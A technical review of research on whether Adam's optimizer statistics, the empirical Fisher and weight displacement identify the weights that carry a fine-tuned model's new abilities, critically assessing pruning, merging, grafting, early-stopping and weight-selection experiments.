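The experiments are good evidence that v can replace the empirical Fisher in these methods. They are weaker evidence that either one finds important weights, because several of the baselines were easy to beat. The pruning score, for example, is the Fisher times the squared weight. Pruning the smallest weights might do nearly as well, so a random baseline can't show how much of the gain comes from the Fisher. The FISH Mask comparison also used only random masks as a baseline. Similar results don't mean that v and the Fisher selected the same weights, since many different masks might work.

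FISH Mask is the setting closest to an update signature, but Li and colleagues describe the experiment ambiguously. They write that they kept the fine-tuned values of 50% of the weights and reset the others, but their results table lists 0.50%, the density that Sung and colleagues used. If Li and colleagues reset weights after ordinary fine-tuning, the test was a form of grafting and the result concerns sufficiency. If they trained only the selected weights, as Sung and colleagues did, the result concerns trainability.

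All of these models have fewer than a billion weights. In the one comparison on a larger model, the advantage in merging disappeared. Mahdavinia and colleagues merged five fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and got an average score of 0.551 with plain averaging, 0.541 with Fisher weighting and 0.536 with √v weighting. They attribute the lack of advantage to v being similar across the five models. Their results improved when they first used v to choose which changes to keep, a step they call Fast Fisher Grafting.

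### When v would equal the curvature

Mahdavinia and colleagues also offer a proof that, under two assumptions, v is proportional to curvature. One part of the loss's curvature comes from how the loss bends as the model's outputs change, and the second comes from how the outputs bend as the weights change. Their first assumption is that, late in training, the outputs are nearly linear in the weights. The second part then vanishes, leaving the true Fisher.

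The second assumption is perfect calibration, meaning that for every input the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies of the outputs. True labels then behave like samples from the model, so the empirical Fisher matches the true Fisher. The mean gradient μ is also zero, so squaring a batch average gives the empirical Fisher divided by B. The right-hand column of the one-weight table shows this case.

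A model's outputs are plausibly close to linear in its weights during a short fine-tuning run, because the weights don't move far. The five Llama models trained for one epoch in batches of 128, or about 230 to 2,600 steps. At the learning rates used, hardly any weight can have moved by more than about 0.007. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) reports that quadratic approximations of a language model's loss predict training well over short periods, which is some indirect support for near-linearity. But a quadratic approximation of the loss can include curvature from the outputs, so its accuracy doesn't establish that the outputs are linear.

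Perfect calibration is much less plausible. It requires correct probabilities for every prompt, whereas calibration usually only requires them to be right on average. Training for a single epoch helps, because the model can't lower its loss by memorizing examples it will see again. But the proof describes gradients at the final weights, and v also includes gradients from earlier in the run. If Mahdavinia and colleagues used the default β₂, the v of their shortest run gives nearly equal weight to all 230 steps. If the model had already been perfectly calibrated to the new data in the first of these steps, it would have had nothing to learn from that data.

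Researchers also disagree about whether curvature should follow v or its square root. The proof supports v. Mahdavinia and colleagues use v for their masks but √v for merging. *Obliviate* (2026), a method for removing data from recommender systems, assumes without testing that curvature is proportional to √v. The choice can change which weights a mask selects. If one weight's v is 100 times another's but it moved a fifth as far, it scores four times as high with v × Δw² and less than half as high with √v × Δw².

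### The objection to the empirical Fisher

*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) argues that the empirical Fisher doesn't generally measure curvature. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) had raised a similar concern. Despite its name, the empirical Fisher isn't a sample estimate of the Fisher, because its labels don't come from the model.

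In least-squares regression, for instance, each example's contribution to the empirical Fisher is proportional to its squared error, so the empirical Fisher goes to zero as the fit improves, while the curvature does not. The two agree at a minimum of the loss if the model can represent the true distribution and has enough data for its size, but Kunstner and colleagues consider this unlikely for large networks. Good accuracy doesn't guarantee agreement either. In their logistic regression examples, the empirical Fisher was badly wrong for models with at least 85% accuracy and close to the true Fisher for one with 73%.

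They propose that the empirical Fisher is useful because it measures gradient noise, and that its name may be a historical mistake. *OmniOpt* (2026), a survey of optimizers, likewise describes v as an estimate of gradient covariance, which approximates the Fisher and the curvature only under certain conditions. Adam's success as an optimizer doesn't show that v can stand in for the Fisher. *How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?* (Paka-Hegde, 2026) compared Adam with natural gradient descent, which uses the full Fisher to choose its steps. In a network of 692 weights, Adam reached the lowest training loss even though its steps diverged widely from the natural gradient.

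Hwang replies that Kunstner and colleagues used only continuous data, and argues that the observed token should be a reasonable substitute for a language model's own predictions because language models choose among discrete tokens and often put most of the probability on a few of them. This reply is weak because Kunstner and colleagues' examples include classification, which has discrete labels. The one-weight model above also has only two possible tokens, yet its empirical Fisher is off by a factor of nine.

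Ranking weights is less demanding than measuring curvature. Kunstner and colleagues were mainly concerned with optimization, where errors in the empirical Fisher distort the direction and size of every step. A mask depends only on which weights rank highest. Sung and colleagues tried both the true and the empirical Fisher for FISH Mask and found similar performance, which is consistent with the small differences van de Ven found.

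The objection still matters when interpreting the ranking. Examples that the model already predicts confidently and correctly contribute almost nothing to the empirical Fisher. If different weights handle different examples, the weights behind a thoroughly learned skill could score lower than those behind a half-learned one. v may partly make up for this because it averages over many steps, so it retains gradients from before the model learned the skill. In that case, v would be useful for locating a skill because it differs from the Fisher, and agreement with the Fisher would be the wrong test of its usefulness.

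The true Fisher is also not much harder to obtain. Kunstner and colleagues point out that sampling one output per example from the model gives an unbiased estimate of it, using the same amount of computation as the empirical Fisher. This estimate requires the model and suitable inputs, whereas v requires the saved optimizer state.

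## What has been built directly on optimizer records?

Researchers have used training records to explain a model's predictions, to decide when a model should stop generating, and to choose which weights to train. Most of these methods are useful in practice, but few of the experiments compared the chosen weights with other weights, so they give little evidence that the chosen ones are especially relevant to the task.

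### Tracing weight changes to the training text

In 2023, researchers trained three-layer language models on Wikipedia text and saved how much each training example changed each weight at every step. The records took up 882 GB for a model with about 750,000 weights, excluding the weights tied to individual words. The researchers kept the 1,000 largest changes at each step and looked for words that were unusually common in the text that produced them. The weights of one neuron in the last layer often changed sharply when the text contained "war", and sometimes when it contained "church" or "storm".

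As a check, setting the neuron's weights to zero changed the prediction in 56% of the cases where the model predicted "war" before or after the ablation. The neuron's activations had shown no special response to the word, so the training record revealed a connection that was hard to see in the finished model.

The nature of the connection is less clear. In most of their examples, the ablation made the model predict "war" where it had predicted something else, so the neuron seems to suppress the word. Predictions of "film" changed just as often, though the method hadn't linked that word to this neuron. Only half of the 46 neurons they examined showed a link to particular words. They didn't report ablating neurons that the method had not selected, so there is no baseline for the 56%.

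These models used plain gradient descent, where a large change means a large gradient. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ExPLAIND*, worked out a similar method for AdamW. Adam's m is a weighted sum of past gradients, and each gradient is a sum over training examples. For a given v, it is therefore possible to divide each step exactly among the examples:

```
effect of example k through weight i at step s
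  = (average slope of the output along weight i during the step)
    × (part of the weight's movement due to example k)
```

The effects of all weights, steps and examples, plus a similar term for weight decay, add up to the total change in the model's output. In three small networks, the sums reproduced every classification when Eichin and colleagues measured the slope at 100 points along each step.

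Because weights interact, the scores can add up to the correct total even if the individual scores aren't meaningful. Eichin and colleagues tested the individual scores by pruning a small image classifier. They kept the highest-scoring weights and set the rest to zero, leaving the output layer intact. With 70% to 99% of the weights removed, the classifier was about as accurate as one pruned by an established method that includes retraining. This suggests that the scores find useful weights, but there was no comparison with a random mask to show how much the scores help.

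Eichin and colleagues also tested whole layers in a small transformer learning addition modulo 113. The scores suggested that the middle layers had formed a general solution before the outer layers adapted to it. When they copied the trained attention layer and the layer after it into a fresh network, the network generalized within 200 training steps, compared with about 1,900 originally. This supports their account of the layers, but it is not evidence for the scores of individual weights.

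### EDIT's map of a LoRA adapter

*EDIT* stores its map for a model fine-tuned with LoRA, which adds the product of its two trained matrices, B and A, to a frozen weight matrix W:

```
W_adapted = W + c · B A
```

Here c is a constant. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the rank is 128, B is 4,096 by 128 and A is 128 by 4,096, so together they have about a sixteenth as many entries as W. A is initialized with random values and B with zeros, so the adapted model starts out identical to the original.

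The entries of B are not weights of the original model, and their sizes are partly arbitrary, because doubling a column of B and halving the matching row of A leaves the product BA unchanged. A map made from B alone therefore depends on how training divided the change between A and B.

Hsieh and colleagues start from Ū, the average of Adam's steps on B over the whole run. They use it while the model generates text, which it does in blocks, filling in more tokens at each pass:

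```
u[p]   = √( Σⱼ Ū[p,j]² )                      for each output feature p
sim(s) = cosine similarity of f(s) and u      for each visible token s
P(s)   = exp(sim(s)) / Σ exp(sim)             over the visible tokens
D      = KL divergence between P at this pass and at the last one
```

The vector f(s) holds token s's activations at the output of B, taken from the query matrix in the last layer. D covers only tokens visible at both passes. Generation of a block stops once D has stayed below a threshold δ for 6 to 12 consecutive passes, depending on the task.

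The table compares early stopping with running all passes on the same fine-tuned model. Each cell gives the accuracy in percent without and with early stopping, then the share of passes saved. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle, MATH500 and GSM8K contain maths problems, and GPQA contains difficult science questions.

| Task | 128 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 19.5 → 28.9 (37%) | 20.7 → 31.6 (68%) | 20.3 → 27.7 (48%) |
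| Sudoku | 11.4 → 16.1 (40%) | 8.2 → 11.3 (42%) | 5.0 → 7.6 (36%) |
| MATH500 | 26.2 → 27.4 (41%) | 30.4 → 32.8 (36%) | 35.4 → 36.6 (23%) |
| GSM8K | 69.8 → 67.3 (33%) | 77.0 → 77.6 (19%) | 81.2 → 76.2 (12%) |
| GPQA | 23.0 → 25.5 (37%) | 20.5 → 27.7 (37%) | 26.3 → 26.1 (24%) |

Accuracy rose in 12 of the 15 settings, and Hsieh and colleagues explain that later passes can overwrite correct answers. On GSM8K at 512 tokens, accuracy fell by five points because the signal often settled before the reasoning was complete.

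Early stopping is clearly useful here, but these results don't show that the map identifies reasoning. Hsieh and colleagues didn't try a shuffled map, a random one or one from another task. Any of these might have worked, because once a token's activations stop changing, their similarity to any fixed vector stops changing too. They also didn't compare EDIT with running fewer passes. For Countdown at 256 tokens, δ was 0.55 after the first block, while the average D in a separate test on GSM8K was 0.089. If D was similar on Countdown, the rule was close to a fixed limit on the number of passes.

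There are two other reasons to doubt the interpretation. Every entry of u is positive or zero, but activations can be negative, so a token whose activations on the "important" features are large and negative gets a low similarity score. Fine-tuning also added little ability to locate, since it raised accuracy by at most 3.9 points over the original model and lowered it in 6 of the 15 settings.

Hsieh and colleagues compared different matrices and chose B in the query matrix because it gave the lowest average D, 0.089, against 0.117 to 0.142 for the alternatives. But a vector that gave every token the same similarity would have a D of zero and contain no information about reasoning. They also prove that, under certain conditions, continuing would not change which visible token has the highest similarity. This guarantee doesn't cover the text itself, and their proof holds however the similarity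 is calculated.

### Choosing weights by momentum

*MoFO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses m to reduce forgetting during fine-tuning. At each step, the optimizer computes m and v for every weight, as Adam does, but updates only the weights with the largest absolute m in each matrix, typically the top 5% to 15%. Fast Fisher Grafting instead selects among changes after training has finished.

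Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on 39,500 maths examples raised its GSM8K accuracy from 13.7% to 47.7% with MoFO at 15%, and to 49.4% with ordinary fine-tuning. Its average score across common sense, factual knowledge and coding fell from 43.9 to 38.3 with ordinary fine-tuning, but was 44.3 with MoFO.

Unlike most work in this area, the paper includes a random control. The table gives results for each rule with 10% of the weights allowed to change per step.

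| Weights moved at each step | GSM8K | General abilities |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.4 | 38.3 |
| Random 10% | 35.0 | 44.0 |
| Largest gradient | 40.2 | 45.2 |
| Largest m/√v | 42.2 | 44.5 |
| Largest m | 45.4 | 45.5 |

Even random selection prevented the forgetting, so keeping old abilities is no evidence that a rule finds the right weights. These models more likely kept their abilities because they stayed closer to the original model. In earlier tests, Chen and colleagues found that forgetting increased with distance from the original.

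The GSM8K results show that which weights are selected matters for learning. Selecting by m scored 10.4 points higher than selecting at random and 3.2 points higher than selecting by m/√v. Chen and colleagues suggest that dividing by √v hides differences in importance, which is consistent with m/√v depending little on the size of the gradient.

This still does not test a fixed set of weights, because the selection changes during training under both rules. Over about 620 steps, the random rule moves nearly every weight around 60 times, so it spreads small changes over the whole model. Selection by m concentrates the changes more, but in a test on Pythia-160M with 3% of the weights moving per step, about 30% had changed noticeably after some 200 steps. A better control would train one random mask throughout, with its own best learning rate. Random selection also does better when it covers more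 weights. A method that trains a random half of each layer's matrices at each step scored 47.5% on GSM8K and 43.8 on general abilities, almost the same as MoFO at 15%.

MoFO uses m to choose the next update, and m can affect a model only through its updates. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (Xu, 2026) showed this by copying optimizer records between two fine-tuning runs of Qwen2.5-0.5B with LoRA and AdamW. Both runs trained on lists of numbers written by a model, but in one run that model had a hidden preference for owls. Copying m from the owl run into the neutral run left the outputs exactly the same at first, but as training continued on neutral data, the weights began to diverge from those of an unaltered neutral run. Copying the weights and m together reproduced the owl run's later state almost perfectly, while copying v alone had almost no effect.

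Xu also trained the two runs further in three deliberately different ways. The stored difference increased the preference for owls in one case, decreased it by the same amount in another and had almost no effect in the third. So m can store a trace of the training data without determining how that trace will affect behaviour. Once training stops, the final m has no further effect, and any map based on it has to be tested on the weights.

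### Choosing weights with a short trial run

Han, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, select weights before the main training begins. They train a copy of the model on each task for one epoch, compare it with the original, and then train only the top 5% on that task. One version of the score averages the size of the displacement and the Fisher information, after putting both on the same scale. The other favours weights whose updates point in a different direction from their updates on other tasks:

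```
specificity = 1 − average cosine similarity with the other tasks' updates
```

Neither version reads Adam's m or v. The method also seems to select whole matrices. The cosine similarity of two single numbers can only be +1 or −1, which is too coarse to pick out the top 5% of individual weights, and Han and colleagues later transfer their selections between models by matrix name.

After training on maths, then medicine, then code, LLaMA3-8B averaged 27.5 across the three with ordinary fine-tuning, 46.3 with LoRA, 58.1 when training only weights chosen by the displacement-and-Fisher score, and 63.3 with those chosen by the specificity score. This is a large practical gain, but the experiment didn't include a random selection of the same size for comparison. Training fewer weights may account for much of the gain, since the displacement-and-Fisher average fell to 49.9 when 30% of the weights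 were trained and to 27.5 when all of them were.

Selections from LLaMA3-8B also worked on Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from another family. With the displacement-and-Fisher score, Qwen2.5-14B reached 76.3 using the borrowed selection and 75.3 using its own, while the best competing method reached 62.3. Han and colleagues see this as evidence that different models share a "functional blueprint" for a task. But a borrowed selection would also do well if the exact choice of matrices mattered little.

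Longer trial runs gave worse selections. The displacement-and-Fisher score fell from 58.1 after one epoch to 55.9 after two and 52.9 after three, and the specificity score fell from 63.3 to 58.7. Han and colleagues suggest that longer training spreads changes through the model and hides the weights specific to the task. If so, averaging over a whole run, as EDIT does, could make a map worse. The evidence is limited, because small changes in the share of weights trained also shifted results by several points.

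### Who can check the maps

Anyone with the original model and the task data can repeat TRACE's selection, and MoFO computes m as it trains. EDIT's map is harder to check because that requires a record of the whole run, and developers seldom release even the final optimizer state. For a fully fine-tuned model with 8 billion weights, m and v take 64 GB at 32-bit precision, four times as much as the weights at 16-bit precision.

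EDIT's reduced map is small, at about 16 KB per matrix, or 1.5 MB for all the query, key and value matrices in an 8 GB model. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that developers publish such data with their models. Without this data, an outsider could rerun the fine-tuning, but would need the same examples in nearly the same order to match the final m, because m reflects only the most recent batches.

If the developer has released the LoRA matrices separately, anyone could run an easier check by computing u from the finished B, which is closely related to EDIT's average step, and seeing whether early stopping works as well. If it does, the record of the training run adds nothing for early stopping beyond what the finished adapter provides.

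## Do the weights that changed most carry the new ability?

Grafting only the largest weight changes into the original model directly tests whether they carry the new ability. In the experiments so far, they often carry a good part of it, but other selections of the same number of weights do better. How few weights are enough depends heavily on the optimizer.

### Searching for a tiny mask

In 2023, Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 13 text-classification tasks and looked for a small set of weights, called a mask, whose fine-tuned values would reproduce the result when grafted into the original model. Their search started with the 0.001% of weights that changed most and gave every weight in the model an adjustable number controlling whether it switched into or out of the mask. They then ran a hundred steps of gradient descent on these numbers to lower the grafted model's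 loss on the task, keeping the original and fine-tuned values of the weights fixed. The final mask contained at most 0.01% of the weights, or fewer than 8,500.

The grafted models kept over 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy, but that figure includes accuracy the original model already had. The table compares the learned masks with two other kinds of mask at the same density. Scores are percent accuracy, except for QQP, which uses F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

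| Task | Full fine-tuning | Learned mask | Highest Fisher before fine-tuning | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 92.3 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 77.8 |
| AG News (topic) | 92.7 | 91.1 | 80.3 | 65.8 |
| QNLI (does the sentence answer the question?) | 88.0 | 84.7 | 65.1 | 50.7 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 79.6 | 76.3 | 57.0 | 51.6 |

A random mask this sparse changes almost nothing, so the scores in the last column are close to the original model's. With those scores as the baseline, the learned masks recovered all of the improvement on SST-2, 94% on AG News, 91% on QNLI and 88% on QQP, using only one weight in 10,000.

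Masks of the weights that moved most did much worse at this density, although many of those weights were also in the learned masks. Panigrahi and colleagues concluded that the set of weights that change a lot is neither small nor closely connected to the task. Choosing the weights with the highest Fisher values before fine-tuning also worked less well, and these masks shared only about a tenth of their weights with the learned ones. Sung and colleagues had found that such weights are good ones to train, but ordinary fine-tuning evidently relies on other weights.

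The results call for caution because the search is itself a kind of training. Choosing 8,500 weights out of 85 million takes about 125,000 bits, while the labels for QNLI, with 4,096 examples in each of two classes, contain only about 8,000. The search could learn part of the task by picking changes that happen to help, regardless of where fine-tuning had put the ability. Running the same search on random changes of the same size would show how much it can learn this way, but the paper doesn't include that control. Still, the grafted models gave the same answer as the fully fine-tuned ones on 95% of single-sentence examples and 89% of sentence pairs, which is some evidence that the masks reproduce the fine-tuned model.

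The grafted models were also better calibrated than the fine-tuned ones and did better on new data. On QNLI, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 10.2 points for the fine-tuned model and 1.0 for the grafted model, which was less overconfident. When Panigrahi and colleagues tested the QNLI models on SNLI, a different sentence-pair task, the grafted model scored 80.1% and the fully fine-tuned one 62.1%. So the tiny mask leaves out some of what fine-tuning changed, and leaving it out improves results on new data.

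### Why Adam makes sparse grafts harder to find

These results come from plain stochastic gradient descent. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned with AdamW on SST-2 and QNLI, they found no sparse mask that performed well. Sparse grafts reappeared when they added an L1 penalty to the loss, which charges the model for the total distance its weights move:

```
loss = task loss + 0.001 × Σᵢ |Δwᵢ|
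```

They didn't explain this, but Adam's step rule suggests a reason. Gradient size has little effect on Adam's steps, so the model has to learn the task through small changes to a great many weights, and any 8,500 of these changes have little combined effect. With gradient descent, a few weights with very large gradients can account for most of what the model learns.

The L1 penalty adds a term of constant size 0.001 to each weight's gradient, which pulls the weight back towards its original value. If the task's average gradient on a weight is smaller than 0.001, the weight drifts back to where it started, but if the task's gradient is 1, the penalty makes almost no difference. The penalty therefore restores the influence of gradient size.

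One result fits this explanation less well. Panigrahi and colleagues trained a single model on eight tasks at once with AdamW and found sparse masks for the individual tasks without any penalty. They speculate that training on many tasks causes a model's skills to form in separate places. But this search also started from an empty mask instead of the most-moved weights, so the number of tasks was not the only difference.

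The required mask density varied even when the optimizer stayed the same. GPT-2 small, which generates text, needed masks covering 0.05% of the weights, and RoBERTa needed 0.03% when it had up to 50,000 training examples per class. For a large language model fine-tuned with AdamW, 0.01% is probably far too low.

### Adding the second moment to displacement

Fast Fisher Grafting, the method of Mahdavinia and colleagues, keeps the changes with the highest v × Δw² across the whole model and reverts the rest. The full second-order estimate of the loss shows what this score leaves out. Suppose reverting some weights changes the model by δ, so that δᵢ is −Δwᵢ for a reverted weight and 0 for the others. The change in the loss is then approximately

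```
Σᵢ gᵢ δᵢ  +  ½ Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ δᵢ²  +  ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Hᵢⱼ δᵢ δⱼ
```

Here g is the gradient at the end of fine-tuning, Hᵢᵢ is the curvature along weight i, and Hᵢⱼ describes how weights i and j interact. If training has reached a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero and the first sum disappears. The method also ignores interactions, which removes the third sum. Only the middle sum is left. The score replaces its Hᵢᵢ with v and drops the ½, since a constant factor doesn't affect the ranking.

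Ignoring interactions is a serious simplification. Suppose the loss is ½(a + b − 2)² and fine-tuning moved both weights from 0 to 1. Reverting either weight raises the loss by ½, as the middle sum predicts, but reverting both raises it by 2, twice the predicted total of 1. If the loss is instead ½(a + b)² and fine-tuning moved a from 0 to 1 and b from 0 to −1, reverting either weight again raises the loss by ½, but reverting both leaves it unchanged. The middle sum describes the effect of reverting one weight, and the method reverts billions at once, so the derivation gives a reason to try the score, but only experiments can justify it.

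Mahdavinia and colleagues compared the score with displacement alone on three of their AdamW-trained Llama 3.1 8B models, testing each model at different densities on a benchmark for its own skill. The score matched or beat displacement throughout, with the largest advantage at densities between 1% and 10%.

- **Following precise instructions.** On IFEval, which checks instructions such as length limits, the score was ahead of displacement by 0.10 to 0.16 at densities of 1% to 5%. The fully fine-tuned model scored 0.717.
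- **Coding.** On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the score reached 0.834 at 20% density, compared with 0.788 for the full model.
- **Maths.** On the MATH benchmark, it reached 32.5% at 40% density, compared with 31.6% for the full model.

The IFEval result is the best evidence that v adds something. The benchmark has about 540 prompts, so a gap of 0.10 is unlikely to be due to chance. The instruction-following model also had the shortest run, about 230 steps, which gave noise little time to cancel. That may be why displacement was such a poor guide there.

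The coding result is weaker. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the improvement over the full model is seven or eight problems and could easily be chance. There was also little new ability to locate, because the instruction-following model, which had not been trained on the coding data, already scored 0.688, only 0.10 below the coding model.

These comparisons don't include random masks. The closest substitute is a test in which Mahdavinia and colleagues merged all five of their models. DARE, which discards changes at random, had an average score of 0.417, compared with 0.551 for averaging the models without discarding anything. Fast Fisher Grafting followed by plain averaging scored 0.560. TIES, which keeps the largest displacements and resolves conflicts over their direction, scored 0.565. So in merging, choosing changes with v did no better than an established method based on displacement.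 Fast Fisher Grafting combined with √v weighting scored highest, at 0.582.

### Two scores, two opposite maps

Displacement and the v-based score identify different changes as important. In each attention layer, the query and key matrices pick out tokens, and the value and output matrices determine what information the model takes from them. Ranking by displacement keeps more of the changes to the query and key matrices, while multiplying by v keeps more of the changes to the value and output matrices.

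The table gives the share of changes that each method reverted in the maths model. Both methods reverted 60% of the changes overall.

| Matrix | Displacement | v × squared displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key, first layer | 70% | 99% |
| Value, layer 5 | 58% | 18% |

The query and key weights moved further but got lower scores, so their v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, must be much smaller. This can easily happen under Adam, because how far a weight moves depends little on the size of its gradients.

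The learned masks in RoBERTa give some support to the v-based map. Panigrahi and colleagues found most of the masks' weights in the value matrices, the first layer of each feed-forward block (the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately) and the normalization weights. For most tasks, the weights were concentrated in the middle layers, where the v-based score keeps the most changes in Llama. The search for the masks didn't use v, so the agreement is interesting, though the model, tasks and optimizer were different.

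At 40% density, however, both maps preserved the full performance of the fine-tuned models. Two masks can therefore differ this much in the query and value matrices and both be sufficient. Mahdavinia and colleagues use the masks at this density to describe where each skill is located, but many other masks would also work. The results at 1% to 5% density are better evidence for the v-based map because the displacement-based map fails there.

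The v-based map also contains less detail about individual weights than it seems to. In the query matrices of four early and late layers, the score-based mask completely reverted more than 85% of the rows, each of which holds all the weights that feed one output feature. Displacement masks did not show this pattern. The pattern arises because each value of v is close to the product of one number for its row and one for its column. When Mahdavinia and colleagues used only the row and column sums of v, the merged model's average score fell only from 0.582 to 0.571. In merging, at least, v is useful mainly because it identifies input and output features with large gradients. Some of these features may belong to the base model more than to the task, since v is similar across all five models.

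### Why a group can be cheap to revert and still useful

Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, tested sufficiency and necessity on the same groups of weights. They fine-tuned the last six layers of the image part of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on several image-recognition tasks. The paper gives a learning rate of 0.00001 but doesn't name the optimizer. The results show how much sufficiency and necessity tests can differ, but they don't test displacement, because the weights were grouped by matrix type, not by how far they had moved.

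For each group of weights, the researchers either reverted its changes and kept all the others, or kept its changes and reverted all the others. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost when a group was reverted, and what share of the total improvement it recovered when only that group was kept.

| Task | Accuracy before and after | Revert value and output | Keep only value and output | Revert feed-forward | Keep only feed-forward |
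|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial charts | 13.6 → 98.5 | 0.0 | 81% | 1.4 | 99% |
| Flowers | 78.7 → 99.0 | 1.5 | 55% | 5.0 | 86% |
| Satellite images | 47.0 → 97.7 | 1.0 | 87% | 2.4 | 96% |
| Aircraft | 31.1 → 74.3 | 6.1 | 43% | 12.7 | 68% |
| Flowers, smaller model | 69.7 → 97.4 | 3.0 | 44% | 12.4 | 81% |

On the financial charts, the value and output weights alone recovered 81% of the improvement, even though reverting them made no difference to accuracy. A researcher who only reverted them might therefore wrongly conclude that they had learned nothing. Liao and colleagues had predicted that these weights would recover at most 25%, and all five results were well above that.

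If each group contributed separately to accuracy, the shares recovered by keeping one group at a time would add up to about 100%, and so would the shares lost by reverting one group at a time. With the query and key matrices as a third group, the shares recovered add up to between 130% and 218%, and the shares lost add up to between 3% and 58%.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose fine-tuning has to move an output from 0 to 1, the loss is the squared distance from 1, and one group of weights provides a share s of the movement. Then:

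```
share of improvement recovered by keeping only the group = 1 − (1 − s)²
share of improvement lost by reverting the group         = s²
```

A group of weights that provides 40% of the movement recovers 64% of the improvement when it is the only group kept, but reverting it loses only 16% of the improvement. This can happen even if the groups are not redundant, because the first part of the movement removes most of the loss and the last part removes little.

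The effect is stronger for accuracy, which depends only on whether the correct answer scores higher than the alternatives, not on how much higher. On the financial charts, reverting the value and output weights reduced the average margin between the correct answer and the highest-scoring alternative from 7.6 to 6.1, but the number of correct answers stayed the same.

The margins support this explanation. Keeping only the value and output weights recovered 43% to 87% of the improvement in accuracy but only 22% to 28% of the improvement in margin. The three groups' shares of the margin improvement add up to between 84% and 112%, close to the 100% expected if each group contributed separately. Much of the apparent redundancy therefore seems to come from measuring with accuracy, because several groups push the model towards the same correct answers and one group is often enough to produce them.

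Liao and colleagues call this overlap "operational redundancy". They measured it as the share of the original model's errors that were corrected both by the value and output weights alone and by the feed-forward weights alone. This share was 25% for aircraft and 81% for satellite images. The overlap was smallest on the task where reverting the value and output weights did the most damage.

The choice of weights still matters. Liao and colleagues compared the value and output weights with ten random masks with the same number of weights in each layer, a sixth of those eligible. The value and output weights recovered 48% to 82% of the improvement in loss, compared with 26% to 61% for the random masks, and did better than all ten masks in every setting. But a random sixth of the weights recovered much more than a sixth of the improvement. In the simple model, a group that provides a sixth of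 the movement recovers 31%, and the random masks came close to that in three of the five settings. A high recovery figure is therefore hard to interpret without a random mask for comparison.

These random masks matched the number of weights but not the size of their changes. This matters for a mask chosen by displacement, because its weights by definition changed more than average.

### When the largest changes are mostly noise

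In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) grafted the largest weight changes from models they had trained without Adam or gradients. The training taught Qwen2.5 models to judge whether they could answer a trivia question. The researchers measured this ability with d′, which compares how often a model claims to know the answer when its answer is right with how often it does so when its answer is wrong. A d′ of 0 means the claims carry no information, and 1 is moderately good.

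The models were trained with an evolution strategy. In each of 750 rounds, it made 32 copies of the model, added random noise to every weight of each copy, and tested them. It then shifted the model's weights towards the noise in the copies that did best. This method doesn't produce the optimizer statistics m and v, so only the weights' displacement can be measured.

| Model | Original d′ | Largest 10% of changes | All changes | Share of improvement recovered |
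|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 0.86 | 1.02 | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 83% |

In the smallest model, d′ rose quickly as the largest 5% of changes were applied and more slowly after that. Park and colleagues also applied the changes starting with the smallest, and the smallest 60% had almost no effect. Applying only those changes gives the same model as reverting the largest 40%, so this also tests whether the largest 40% are necessary. The RoBERTa and Llama experiments include no such test. As a group, the largest 40% of changes were both necessary and sufficient for the new ability.

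Park and colleagues suggest that a specialized subnetwork may be responsible, but noise may be a simpler explanation. The noise has the same typical size for every weight, so after 750 rounds the changes should follow nearly the same bell curve throughout the model. In a bell curve, the largest 10% of changes account for 44% of the total squared change, and the smallest 60% account for 13%.

If a weight's contribution is, on average, proportional to its squared change, the largest 10% of changes would provide 44% of the movement. By the formula above, that would recover 69% of the improvement, close to the 75% in the smallest model. The assumption is reasonable when the changes are mostly noise with a small useful part, because the weights that moved furthest also tend to have moved furthest in the useful direction. This explanation also predicts that the largest changes should be spread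 evenly over the layers and types of matrix, as Park and colleagues found.

The same calculation predicts that the smallest 60% of changes should recover about a quarter of the improvement, but they recovered almost none. The ability may therefore be somewhat concentrated in the largest changes, beyond what their size explains, but the patching tests include no random masks that could check this. A random 44% of the weights would have about the same total squared change as the largest 10% of changes. If that random set recovered as much of the ability, the largest changes would matter more only because of their size.

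## Is the pattern specific to the task, or does it reflect the model and the training setup?

A mask can restore a skill and still contain little information about it, if fine-tuning on any other task would have produced much the same mask. Mahdavinia and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama 3.1 8B models on different tasks, and the optimizer's second moments were very similar across them. Much of the pattern that seems specific to a task therefore probably comes from the base model or the training setup.

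### Second moments across tasks

Mahdavinia and colleagues plotted √v for each matrix. In the value matrix of layer 11, the largest entry was about 10,000 times the smallest in both the maths model and the code model. But almost every entry differed by a factor of less than 5 between the two models, and the same input and output features had high values in both. The feed-forward matrices of that layer matched in the same way across the maths, code and instruction-following models.

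If these ratios refer to √v, then v itself spans a factor of 100 million and differs between models by a factor of up to 25. On a logarithmic scale, the largest difference between models is about a sixth of the whole range for both v and √v.

The range depends on the two most extreme entries, so it exaggerates how much a typical weight has in common across tasks. Suppose the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve and 99% of the weights differ by less than a factor of 5. The two models' values would then have a correlation of about 0.8, and roughly a fifth of the variation would be specific to each run. This rough estimate is consistent with a small task-specific difference on top of a large shared pattern.

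Part of the difference may reflect gradient size rather than location, because the code model had much larger gradients overall than the maths model. Doubling every gradient would quadruple every v but leave the ranking of the weights unchanged.

As a control, Mahdavinia and colleagues trained two code models on the same data with different learning-rate schedules. One rate fell along a cosine curve, and the other stayed constant before dropping near the end. The ratios between the two models' second moments were close to 1 throughout, so the schedule doesn't explain the differences between maths and code.

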